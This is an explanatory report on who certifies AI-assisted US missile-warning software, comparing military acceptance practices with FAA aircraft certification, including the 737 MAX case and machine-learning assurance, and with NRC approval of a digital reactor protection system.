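# Certifying nuclear command and control software without an independent authority

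## What certification means and how missile warning works

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a country's leaders detect an attack and direct nuclear forces. Much of the American system dates from the Cold War. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a Congressional Budget Office projection that sustaining and modernizing them will cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. Missile warning is the part of NC3 that detects launches with satellites and radars and assesses whether an attack is under way. It relies on software at almost every step between the sensor and the president.

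Anyone deciding how far to trust a piece of that software needs to know who, outside the organizations that build and use it, has the power to refuse it. For a new airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has that power. It must approve the design, and it neither builds airliners nor runs an airline. For warning software, the answer is much harder to find because the approvals happen mostly inside the Department of Defense, under classification. The Department of Energy also certifies some parts of the nuclear system, as does the National Security Agency, which is itself a defense agency.

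### Four acts that look like approval

Testing means running a system and recording what it does. Before one of its deliveries, the Space Force's new ground system for warning satellites, FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), went through a trial period in which its basic framework had to handle real-world events. According to GPS World, it performed much like the system it was replacing. The trial produced evidence but did not oblige anyone to act on it. A system that does badly in tests can still enter service if nobody with authority objects.

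In independent verification, an organization separate from the developer checks the software. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the department's office for buying commercial technology, prepared for such a check in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a 2026 solicitation for software to analyze missile threats. Vendors must supply documentation that lets the government evaluate their algorithms, models, and training and test data. Government engineers who did this evaluation would be independent of the developer but not of the customer, and they would only advise whoever decides.

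Operational acceptance is a military user's decision that a delivered system is fit for its mission. *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an article by Sodders for Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, describes it as official approval that a system is ready for real operations. The 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted the second FORGE delivery from Space Systems Command on 23 September 2025, Space Operations Command announced. Acceptance can be more than a formality. When the Space Force took over a new long-range radar in Alaska, it accepted the missile warning function but put off accepting the radar's other function, tracking objects in space, until after further trials, ExecutiveGov reported.

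Certification is a formal decision by a named authority that a system meets stated requirements and may enter service. The FAA's type certificate for an airliner is a familiar example. Without a named authority or stated requirements, an approval is only someone's favorable opinion of the product. A certifier is independent if it has the power to refuse certification, does not build, buy or operate the system, and does not answer to anyone who does.

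The squadron that accepts a warning system also operates it and belongs to the service that bought it, so its acceptance is not independent certification. Acceptance is still the step most easily mistaken for independent certification, because the squadron can refuse the system. Even a system described as "certified" may not have been certified independently, since the command that uses a warning system has sometimes certified it.

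### From a launch to the president

Missile warning starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a ballistic missile's engine from orbit. The United States uses the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which it began deploying in 2011, and what remains of an older constellation from the 1970s. Some SBIRS satellites are in geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation, and others follow long elliptical orbits. Once the engine burns out, the missile is far harder to follow in infrared. Ground radars then detect and track it, whether it came from a silo or a submarine.

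Both kinds of sensor produce detections rather than warnings, and most detections have nothing to do with missiles. Software on the ground combines detections that seem to belong to one moving object into a track, estimates how the object is moving, and passes the track on. FORGE is taking over this work for the satellites. Its managers told Sodders that it will also match SBIRS detections with data from ground radar, and that the older system could not process the volume of data expected from planned constellations in lower orbits.

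Crews in the space warning squadrons then judge the tracks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing arrangement as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking and people interpreting. A larger system, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, gathers the warnings from satellites, radars and nuclear explosion sensors so commanders can assess whether North America or American assets or allies elsewhere are under attack.

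If the assessment points to an attack, officers bring the president and senior military leaders together in a secure conference. Time pressure is worst at this stage. The president would have tens of minutes at best, and perhaps much less, to review the options and choose one, according to Trevithick (2025), in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. The people in the conference work from the assessment and from planning tools that build on it, not from raw sensor data. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe warning, decision support and targeting as one continuous cycle in which each stage uses the output of the one before. An error that gets past the warning crews can therefore affect both decision support and targeting.

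The main defense against such errors is "dual phenomenology", the military term for comparing two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar. Sunlight glinting off high cloud may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it gives no radar echo. Similarly, an infrared sensor would detect no hot exhaust from a phantom object that a radar fault may produce. Both sensors can be wrong about the same missile only if two unrelated things go wrong at the same time.

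That reasoning covers faults in the sensors but not in a computer downstream of both, where the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose.

### False alarms and missed detections

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or fail to report a real launch (a missed detection). Engineers state false alarms as a rate per year and missed detections as a probability per launch.

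In the worst case, a false alarm leads to a nuclear strike in response to an attack that never happened. Less severe false alarms can still lead commanders to raise alert levels or send bombers into the air, and an adversary may notice and respond in kind. Frequent false alarms also teach crews to distrust their screens. A missed detection leaves less time to respond. If the satellites' report never arrives and a radar provides the first warning, much of the missile's flight is already over, and warheads could reach command posts, bombers on the ground and the leaders themselves before any order goes out.

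Software that sorts tracks typically scores each one and compares the score with a cut-off. A stricter cut-off rejects more sunlit clouds but also more dim or unfamiliar missiles, so it reduces false alarms and increases missed launches. Only better sensors or better analysis can reduce both errors at once.

Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false ones for every real one, according to *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). That is five or six real events a month. Sodders calls the rest false alarms, but "false tracks" is a better term, because crews discard them long before anyone alerts the president. If a developer advertises software that removes most false tracks, that software makes the crews' work easier, but nobody can calculate from that figure how often the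 whole chain would report an attack by mistake.

### Where AI is entering

Some AI was in the warning chain well before the current wave of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes an unclassified workshop of 30 specialists and officials held that February. They broadly agreed that parts of the system already used AI, mainly for early warning and signal processing. They mostly meant "classic" AI, programs that follow rules people wrote, which the military uses to combine data for tactical warning. They thought the United States was probably still exploring machine learning, in which the program derives its own rules from examples. They also knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3, though classified guidance could exist without their knowing it.

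Machine learning in FORGE has since moved from exploration into use, according to its developer, SciTec. The 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted the company's processing software in September 2025. SciTec says the product has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that this makes the system more sensitive to faint threats. That phrase leaves unclear which functions depend on a learned model and what happens when one fails. The first operations center to receive FORGE handles regional missile events and technical intelligence. A different unit, the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, runs the round-the-clock national warning mission, which the Space Force planned for FORGE to support by early 2027.

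Northrop Grumman's filter for missile tracks is the best documented case. It began as the winning entry in an internal Space Systems Command competition, with a total budget of $5.4 million. The filter is trained on real-world data and is meant to separate real tracks from false ones in SBIRS data. It compares dozens of features of a track, such as speed and altitude, with what is known about actual missiles. Sodders reported that in a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, the filter cut false tracks by 80 percent and discarded no real event. At the operational ratio of false to real tracks, that reduction would still leave about 240 false tracks for each real one.

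The absence of missed real events is harder to interpret because the published total combines real and false tracks. If the study's mix resembled the operational one, it included only eighty-odd real events, and zero misses in eighty events is compatible with a true miss rate of three or four percent.

It is also unclear what the filter does with a track it scores as false. In Sodders's account, it reduces the number of false events that operators see. John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would mark a doubtful track as probably not a missile and still show it to the operator, who would decide. The difference matters for safety because an operator can correct a wrong label but not the removal of a track that never reached the screen. If the filter removes tracks, the warning system will miss any missile the filter wrongly rejects, unless another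 sensor catches it. Officers often offer the "human in the loop" as the answer to worries about AI. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command did so at a 2025 panel that Trevithick covered, arguing that corrupted data would corrupt the output. But the human can review only what the system displays.

Space Systems Command expected operational acceptance of the filter by March 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* gave 2025 as the start of operational use in the SBIRS ground stations. The Space Force does not appear to have announced either since. In November 2026, Agahi still discussed what the software could do "if successful". It is safest to describe the filter as contracted and studied, but not confirmed as fielded.

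DIU's plan is at an earlier stage. It was a solicitation, with responses due on 24 September, when Peck (2026) reported it in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Defense News, 11 September). DIU wants software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports, and displays the result within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably two. The alerts would carry confidence scores and could go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automated process, or straight into automated command-and-control workflows.

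DIU wrote the solicitation for space and missile threats in general and didn't mention nuclear warning. It is relevant to nuclear warning because the two missions share equipment. The Congressional Research Service notes that some warning radars also serve missile defense. If the tool came to supply data for nuclear warning, one program would handle both the infrared and the radar data, and a fault in that program could make the comparison between them unreliable.

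The terms require transparent reasoning and a record of where data came from. They list a demonstrated ability to validate the model against representative operational test cases only among the "differentiators", the features that help one bid beat another. Retraining the model while it is in service is also a differentiator, and would mean that the software in use next year differs slightly from the approved version.

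US Strategic Command, the chief customer for these projects, has been the single operational commander for NC3 since a 2018 review and has argued for AI for several years. According to Saltini and colleagues, its previous commander, General Anthony Cotton, told Congress in March 2025 that AI was "central" to modernizing NC3 and that humans would keep the final say over nuclear use. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium that the department was modernizing NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems at the same time. Correll's remark does not place AI in any particular warning system, so it is evidence of a declared direction, but not that any such use has been studied, contracted or fielded.

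## How the FAA certifies aircraft software

Civil aviation has the most developed American system for outside approval of software whose failure can kill people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does comparable work for power reactors. The FAA's worst failure, the Boeing 737 MAX, is unusually well documented, so we can see in detail how an independent certifier can go wrong.

The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and equipment, and approves software only as part of one of these products. Approval of a flight-control program for one airliner does not carry over to another.

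### From application to certificate

A manufacturer starts by applying for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. The certification process has up to eight phases, according to *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026). Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations governs the procedure, and Part 25 contains the airworthiness standards for large airplanes. The application can contain little detail, since *14 C.F.R. Subpart B—Type Certificates* requires an aircraft maker to attach a three-view drawing and whatever preliminary data it has.

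The company and the FAA then agree on the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the date of application. If the design has a novel feature that the rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The two sides work through unusual technical questions in documents called issue papers. Settling the requirements early makes it harder to bend them later to fit the finished product.

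Most companies develop aircraft software under DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. The FAA recognizes the standard in an advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). A company may propose another method, but if it chooses DO-178C, it must follow the standard in all applicable respects.

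DO-178C mostly concerns how developers work and what they must be able to prove afterwards. The company first writes a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which covers what the software does, how serious its failure would be, and how the company will develop and test it. By accepting the plan, the FAA in effect agrees on what will count as evidence. The developers then write requirements, refine them into detailed ones, write the code and test it. They keep a record that links each piece of code to a requirement and each requirement to a test. They must explain or remove any code that no requirement calls for, even if it works.

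The evidence required rises steeply with the severity of failure. DO-178C has five levels, from E (failure has no effect on safety) to A (failure could be catastrophic). Level D has 26 objectives, level C has 62, and level A has 71. At level C the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B they must also take every decision in the code both ways, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. The higher levels also require someone other than the author to do more of the checks. That person can work for the same company, or even on the same team, so this is a weaker safeguard than independent verification.

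FAA specialists, or people acting for them, traditionally review the software at four points: when the plans are ready, during development, during testing, and at the end. They check samples of the work. For example, a reviewer may pick one requirement and follow it through the design and code to the test results. At the end, the company submits a summary of its work, including known problems and departures from the plan. The company must show that the product complies, and the FAA must then find that it does.

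Under section 44704 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the head of the FAA "shall" issue a type certificate upon finding that the product is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the regulations. The FAA cannot issue the certificate without this finding, and the word "shall" means it cannot turn down a compliant design for other reasons. Refusal matters because federal law also prohibits flying a civil aircraft commercially without an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that an individual airplane is safe to operate.

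The FAA keeps its authority after approval. It can order inspections or design changes through airworthiness directives, suspend or revoke a certificate, and ground a fleet immediately by emergency order. It can also delay certification of a new model because of a fault in software already in service. In October 2026 the FAA resumed certification of the 737 MAX 10 after ruling that an anomaly in the 737 MAX flight management system was not a safety risk, as Comoglio (2026) reported in *FAA Clears Boeing 737 MAX 10 Certification After FMS Review*.

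### Company employees acting for the FAA

The FAA delegates most of these findings to private people, as the law allows, and its main program for doing so with large manufacturers is Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing's airliner division moved to this system in 2009. According to AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification*, Boeing employees would oversee tests and certify technologies and new designs on the FAA's behalf, while a dedicated FAA office reviewed the company's internal reports and audited its programs.

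Boeing selects, pays and manages the members of its ODA unit day to day. The FAA (2026) describes the unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". Its members are supposed to be free of pressure from the managers whose work they judge, but they still answer to the company that builds the airplane, so the unit is not an independent certifier. The law allows the FAA to reconsider and reverse a delegate's action at any time, but the FAA must first know that there is something to reconsider.

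The agency depends on delegation partly because it has too few staff. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. At the time, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of around 1,500. The FAA also delegates because the engineers who best understand a new flight-control system are usually those who designed it, and it would have trouble hiring enough engineers with the same expertise.

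### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them farther forward, which changed how the airplane handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail without a command from the pilots. Originally, MCAS activated only in rare high-speed maneuvers, when readings of both the wing's angle to the airflow and the forces on the airplane were abnormal, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees.

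In 2016, during flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. Boeing removed the force reading as a trigger and let MCAS move the tail by about 2.5 degrees at a time, repeatedly. A single faulty angle sensor could now activate the system. That happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA had approved the airplane with an outdated picture of this software. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of the 2016 change, but that key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training did not. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training about how MCAS worked. As a result, that group left MCAS out of its report,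 and pilots never read about it in their manuals. (A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.)

Delegation made matters worse. The FAA delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing's unit, eventually including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. In October 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS, or been involved enough, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate.

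The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee went further in its 2020 report and called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient. Its investigators found that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA knew of this, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorized representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

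A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification process was effective and that delegation should continue. There is some support for this view, since FAA engineers who reviewed every document themselves could still have approved MCAS if the documents described the old version. But the case of the four representatives is strong evidence against it, because they already had the information that the FAA lacked and their job was to act for the FAA.

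DO-178C could not have prevented the crashes either. MCAS met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct an unwanted activation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and is separate from the FAA, found in 2019 that Boeing's tests of that assumption had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off in the cockpit. A certifier that only checks code against requirements will miss such mistakes in the requirements.

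Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airplane's flight path without a crew command, including how it can fail. The FAA may not delegate compliance findings or reviews of safety assessments for critical features of large airplanes until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. It must also approve each member of an ODA unit, and the act set penalties for supervisors who interfere with unit members.

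The act left the members on the company payroll. In 2024, an expert panel created under the act reported that Boeing's reorganization of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly over salaries and furlough rankings.

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It returned part of that power in September 2025, arguing that the change would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly (FAA, 2025). For months, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA saw comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and in July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all MAX and 787 airplanes. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) called progress on quality and trust crucial to Boeing's plans to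 build and deliver more airplanes.

The alternating weeks were a sensible test, but it wasn't blind because Boeing knew whose week it was. They also tested only the final check on finished airplanes. MCAS was a design problem, and Boeing's unit kept its delegated design work while the FAA was issuing the certificates. The FAA renewed the whole authorization, including engineering approvals as well as inspections, for three years from June 2025, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing's Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements*. The 2026 decision is therefore evidence about Boeing's factories but gives little indication of whether its employees would now report a dangerous design.

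### Machine learning

DO-178C assumes that people write the requirements and that every piece of code can be traced back to one. A neural network does not fit that assumption because its behavior depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights set during training, and nobody wrote a requirement for any of them. The FAA acknowledged in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that its existing software guidance was inadequate for such systems.

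Testing has a similar problem. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a 2025 paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from three aerospace companies, points out that every input exercises all of a neural network's neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100 percent coverage, so the measure used to find untested code in ordinary software reveals almost nothing about a neural network.

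The 2024 roadmap separated "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A company may retrain a learned system on new data, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA treated learning systems as a lower-priority research topic. That would be a serious obstacle for the Defense Innovation Unit's missile-threat tool if its model changed in service without new approval.

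The FAA chose to begin with low-risk uses of learned systems and address each through an issue paper. It planned draft policy documents for late 2024 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026, but set no date for an advisory circular. It thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, or 2027 to 2029.

One early case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins deliberately chose a function that rates as level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its intended operating conditions, and its training data and process. Collins and the FAA then agreed in an issue paper on how this evidence could show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the network had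 to meet the usual level D rigor even though it was only one component of a larger system.

The FAA has since told industry which properties of a trained model it wants to measure, including the expected error, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all the inputs the model may receive. It wants evidence about both the model that flies and the process that produced it. This approach suits machine learning better than DO-178C does, but the FAA has so far applied it case by case. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on research done between 2021 and 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in February 2026 would push the FAA to turn recurring answers in issue papers into stable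 policy.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken the opposite approach, writing general rules before approving many products. It published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, covering assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published a planned second proposal applying the framework to particular areas of aviation. Draft guidance that EASA (2026) released in June goes beyond the proposed rules to cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no person present.

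Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA would initially accept only models trained before deployment on labeled examples, and none at levels A or B. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. It advised them to ask whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and what documents, test evidence and audit access the regulator would need.

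Both regulators are helping to develop a joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body. According to the two bodies' slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only models that are trained on labeled examples and do not change in service, and only for functions at level C or below. SAE's first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft in October, with a target of 31 December.

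Civil aviation has no agreed standard for machine learning at levels A and B, where a failure could kill people. Missile warning software would often belong at these levels. A filter that can remove a real missile from an operator's screen is much more critical than a program that suggests a cruising altitude. A filter that only labels doubtful tracks might qualify for a lower level, but only if crews do not come to rely on the labels. Anyone certifying such a filter can use the FAA's methods and some of its questions, but there is no complete set of rules to adopt.

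### Strengths and weaknesses of the FAA as a certifier

The FAA's greatest strength is that its refusals are legally binding, both before an aircraft enters service and afterwards. Its standards are also public, so outsiders can see what a certificate is supposed to mean. The NTSB investigates accidents and can criticize the FAA openly, and foreign regulators can reach their own conclusions. China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the United States did in March 2019, and EASA carried out its own review before letting the airplane return in January 2021. The MAX inquiries were so thorough because investigators obtained internal documents and published much of what they found. Classified software would get far less outside scrutiny.

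The main weakness is that the FAA learns about a product largely from the company that wants it approved. Delegation increases this dependence, and the 2020 reforms have reduced but not ended it. The agency may also come to rely on software for some certification work. In November 2026, its administrator, Bryan Bedford, named certification projects as a possible use of AI (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*).

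The FAA's independence also depends on what it is certifying. It is both the operator and the safety authority for the country's air traffic control system. Johnsson (2026) reported in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* that in October 2026 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA had assessed the risks of its own new AI tool for air traffic. For that tool, the FAA is in much the same position as a military command that certifies the warning system it uses.

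## How the NRC approves reactor safety software

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States and must approve major changes to the systems that shut them down in an emergency. Congress created it in 1974 because a single agency had been responsible for both the success of nuclear power and its safety, much as the FAA is for air traffic control.

### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

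The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took charge of the US nuclear weapons program after the Second World War. From 1954 it also developed civilian nuclear power, promoted it to private companies and regulated the plants they built. During the 1960s, critics increasingly charged that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and where plants could be built were too lax. According to the NRC's own history, by 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should handle promotion and regulation.

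The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the Senate's bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), states the argument most fully. The committee was responding to criticism of a "basic conflict" between the two jobs, but much of its evidence was about resources. In fiscal 1974, regulation received $54 million, or 14 percent of the AEC's combined budget for regulating and developing civilian reactors. The regulators had one laboratory, valued at $1.7 million, while the AEC's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion in all.

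The administration's original bill would have left the new regulator dependent on the development agency's staff or outside contractors for safety research. The committee gave the regulator its own researchers and guaranteed it access to the development agency's information and facilities. The committee also required nuclear companies, their suppliers and their employees to report defects. Without such provisions, even a separate regulator would have had to accept many of the developers' claims without checking them.

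President Ford signed the act on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened in January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy. The AEC's development work, including its work on weapons, went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

### A digital protection system at Limerick

In September 2022, Constellation asked the NRC for permission to replace several analog safety systems at Limerick, its two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, with a single digital system from Westinghouse. The change required amendments to the plant's operating licenses, which the NRC issued on 2 January 2026. World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* reported that Limerick is the first operating American plant with permission for such a broad digital retrofit. The NRC's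 *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) contains the decision and the staff's reasons for it.

The new system has four separate channels that read the plant's sensors and compare the readings with set limits. For most functions, if two of the four detect a problem, the system acts, for example by shutting down the reactor or starting emergency cooling. Under NRC rules, no single failure may disable this protection, and a fault in the ordinary control systems must leave it intact. If the system fails, it must enter a safe state or another state that the company can show to be acceptable. This requirement is reasonable for a reactor, which can usually be shut down if there is doubt, but missile warning software has no equivalent state because a false alarm and a failure to warn of a real attack can both be disastrous.

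The NRC's quality-assurance rules cover how the company and its suppliers work. Someone other than the original designer must check each design. Companies must follow written procedures, control what they buy, and record and correct defects. For Limerick, Westinghouse used a computer platform and a software development manual that the NRC had already approved for general use. Constellation then had to answer more than twenty questions about how the platform would work at this plant.

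A verification team at Westinghouse reviews the code, tests its modules and traces each requirement through the design and code to a test. Another team tests the complete system. Both teams work for the vendor, so their verification is not independent. Constellation supervises Westinghouse under an oversight plan, and the NRC staff reviewed a summary of that plan and audited some of the underlying documents. Unlike the FAA, the NRC does not let company employees make findings on its behalf, but it too depends on the companies for most of its information.

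The staff asked many questions, and Constellation supplemented its application with 30 letters over more than three years. Even so, the NRC approved the system before testing was complete. Westinghouse had not finished the factory acceptance test, and the staff had noted 51 differences between the production hardware and the samples used in earlier qualification tests. The amended licenses require Constellation to complete its seismic, environmental and electromagnetic testing before it restarts each reactor with the new system.

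### When every copy has the same fault

Four channels protect well against a broken circuit board, but if they all run the same software, one error in it can disable all four at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Missile warning has the same weakness wherever one program handles both the infrared and the radar data.

The NRC has had a policy on common-cause failures in digital systems since 1993. The NRC staff later reported that the policy had worked but did not allow risk calculations in deciding whether the most important systems needed a different automatic backup. The commission has since expanded the policy to allow them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2024), a panel of outside experts, wrote to the staff in March 2024 about the draft of the latest guidance for reviewers. The staff then used that guidance at Limerick. The committee can criticize the staff's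 work in public, but it only advises and cannot block an approval.

The policy requires a company to assume that the software has failed and show that the plant would cope. Constellation simulated the transients and accidents in Limerick's safety analysis with the main software providing no automatic protection. Radiation doses had to stay below 10 percent of the NRC's guideline for the more common disturbances and below the full guideline for serious accidents. Constellation relied on a second automatic system, built on different technology, and on operators, who would not need to start safety equipment by hand for the first ten minutes. It also analyzed ten cases in which a safety system started up for no reason, so the analysis covered the reactor equivalents of both a missed detection and a false alarm.

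The hardest dispute was over the component interface modules, small devices through which both the main and backup systems send commands to valves and pumps. If a hidden defect disabled all the modules at once, operators could not use either system to control this equipment from the control room.

Constellation argued that the module was simple and had no such defect. The module's logic is configured directly into a chip, so it contains no microprocessor and runs no software in the ordinary sense. The NRC staff decided to review it as a complex device because of its number of submodules, internal states and lines of code. They found that a 2015 simulation could not test some of its functions. Later tests of the assembled equipment used only expected inputs, so they were unlikely to reveal a defect that appears only under unexpected conditions.

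The NRC's *Options Available to Constellation to Address the Limerick Proposed Plant Protection System* set out ways to resolve the problem. Constellation could thoroughly test the logic and hardware together, or accept a license condition requiring such a test before restart. Instead, it ran more simulations in 2025 and used a verification tool to show that the simulated logic matched the logic in the chip.

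The staff accepted this evidence without the physical test. They concluded that the simulations had substantially reduced the chance of a hidden defect, that alarms would promptly reveal failed modules, and that operators could use other controls if needed, some of them outside the control room. This compromise is defensible for a power plant, where people can walk to the equipment and operate it by hand, but it would be much harder to defend for missile warning, where the people who might correct an error have only minutes and depend on the same screens.

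### Publishing a decision that contains secrets

The NRC wrote two versions of its Limerick evaluation, one containing proprietary information and a public one with that information blanked out. For example, the public passage on whether the interface module is simple omits the details of the chip's design, but it still includes what Constellation claimed, what kinds of evidence the staff considered and why the staff disagreed with the claim. The public version also omits the name of the verification tool but includes the staff's reasons for accepting the tool.

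Companies also divide their own filings into public and proprietary parts. Constellation's *Supplement to License Amendment Request to Revise the Licensing and Design Basis* (2023) has a public cover letter and a proprietary attachment. Constellation's original application mistakenly included proprietary information in the public parts, so the NRC withdrew the whole application from public view, and the company filed a replacement a year later.

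The NRC also keeps some security information secret. The public knows that Limerick's license requires Constellation to follow a security plan that the NRC approved, but cannot read the plan.

A certifier of warning software could do the same, withholding sensitive figures but publishing its questions, methods and decision. The public version would probably be less informative than Limerick's. Reactor accidents, safety rules and dose limits are public knowledge, so an outside engineer can work out much of the context around a withheld figure. In missile warning, even the requirements may be classified, including how many false alarms or missed launches are acceptable.

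The public record continues after approval. The NRC corrected the Limerick amendments in February 2026. In July, Constellation applied for another change that would restore some flexibility in how long equipment may stay out of service (*License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply RICT Applications*, 2026).

### The 2025 executive orders

In February 2025, President Trump signed *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, an order that requires independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit significant new rules to the White House budget office for review. In May he signed *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which directed the NRC to set binding deadlines for its decisions, including no more than 18 months for a new reactor and a year for extending the operation of an existing one. It also directed the NRC to reconsider its radiation limits in consultation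 with agencies such as the Departments of Defense and Energy.

The administration argues for White House review on the grounds that officials who exercise executive power should answer to an elected president. It wants deadlines because it believes excessive caution also does harm. According to the May order, only two reactors authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and the NRC has tried to protect people from remote risks while ignoring the economic and strategic harm of doing so. The industry has similar complaints. At the signing, Constellation's chief executive, Joseph Dominguez, said companies were wasting time on permitting and answering unimportant questions.

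This criticism has some merit. Three years is a long time to wait for a modern control system if the old one is wearing out. Congress had also directed the NRC to work more efficiently in a 2024 law that both parties supported. But the count of reactors is weak evidence against the regulator. Utilities never built several of the reactors that the NRC licensed, and the owners of the V.C. Summer project in South Carolina abandoned two half-built reactors in 2017 because of their cost.

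The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that the orders undermine the separation Congress made in 1974. Its *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* objects to White House review, to the shorter timelines, and to giving the two departments, which have an incentive to speed up AI adoption, a say on radiation limits. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a longer report for the institute, link the changes to data centers' demand for electricity. They warn that political pressure could lead regulators to tolerate more radiation, and that AI companies' investments in their own nuclear suppliers create conflicts of interest.

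The institute's further claim that neither department has relevant experience with radiation limits is wrong about the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's laboratories and weapons plants and sets radiation limits for its own workers. The better objection is that the department promotes nuclear power, so consulting it on safety limits brings back some of the conflict of interest that Congress tried to remove.

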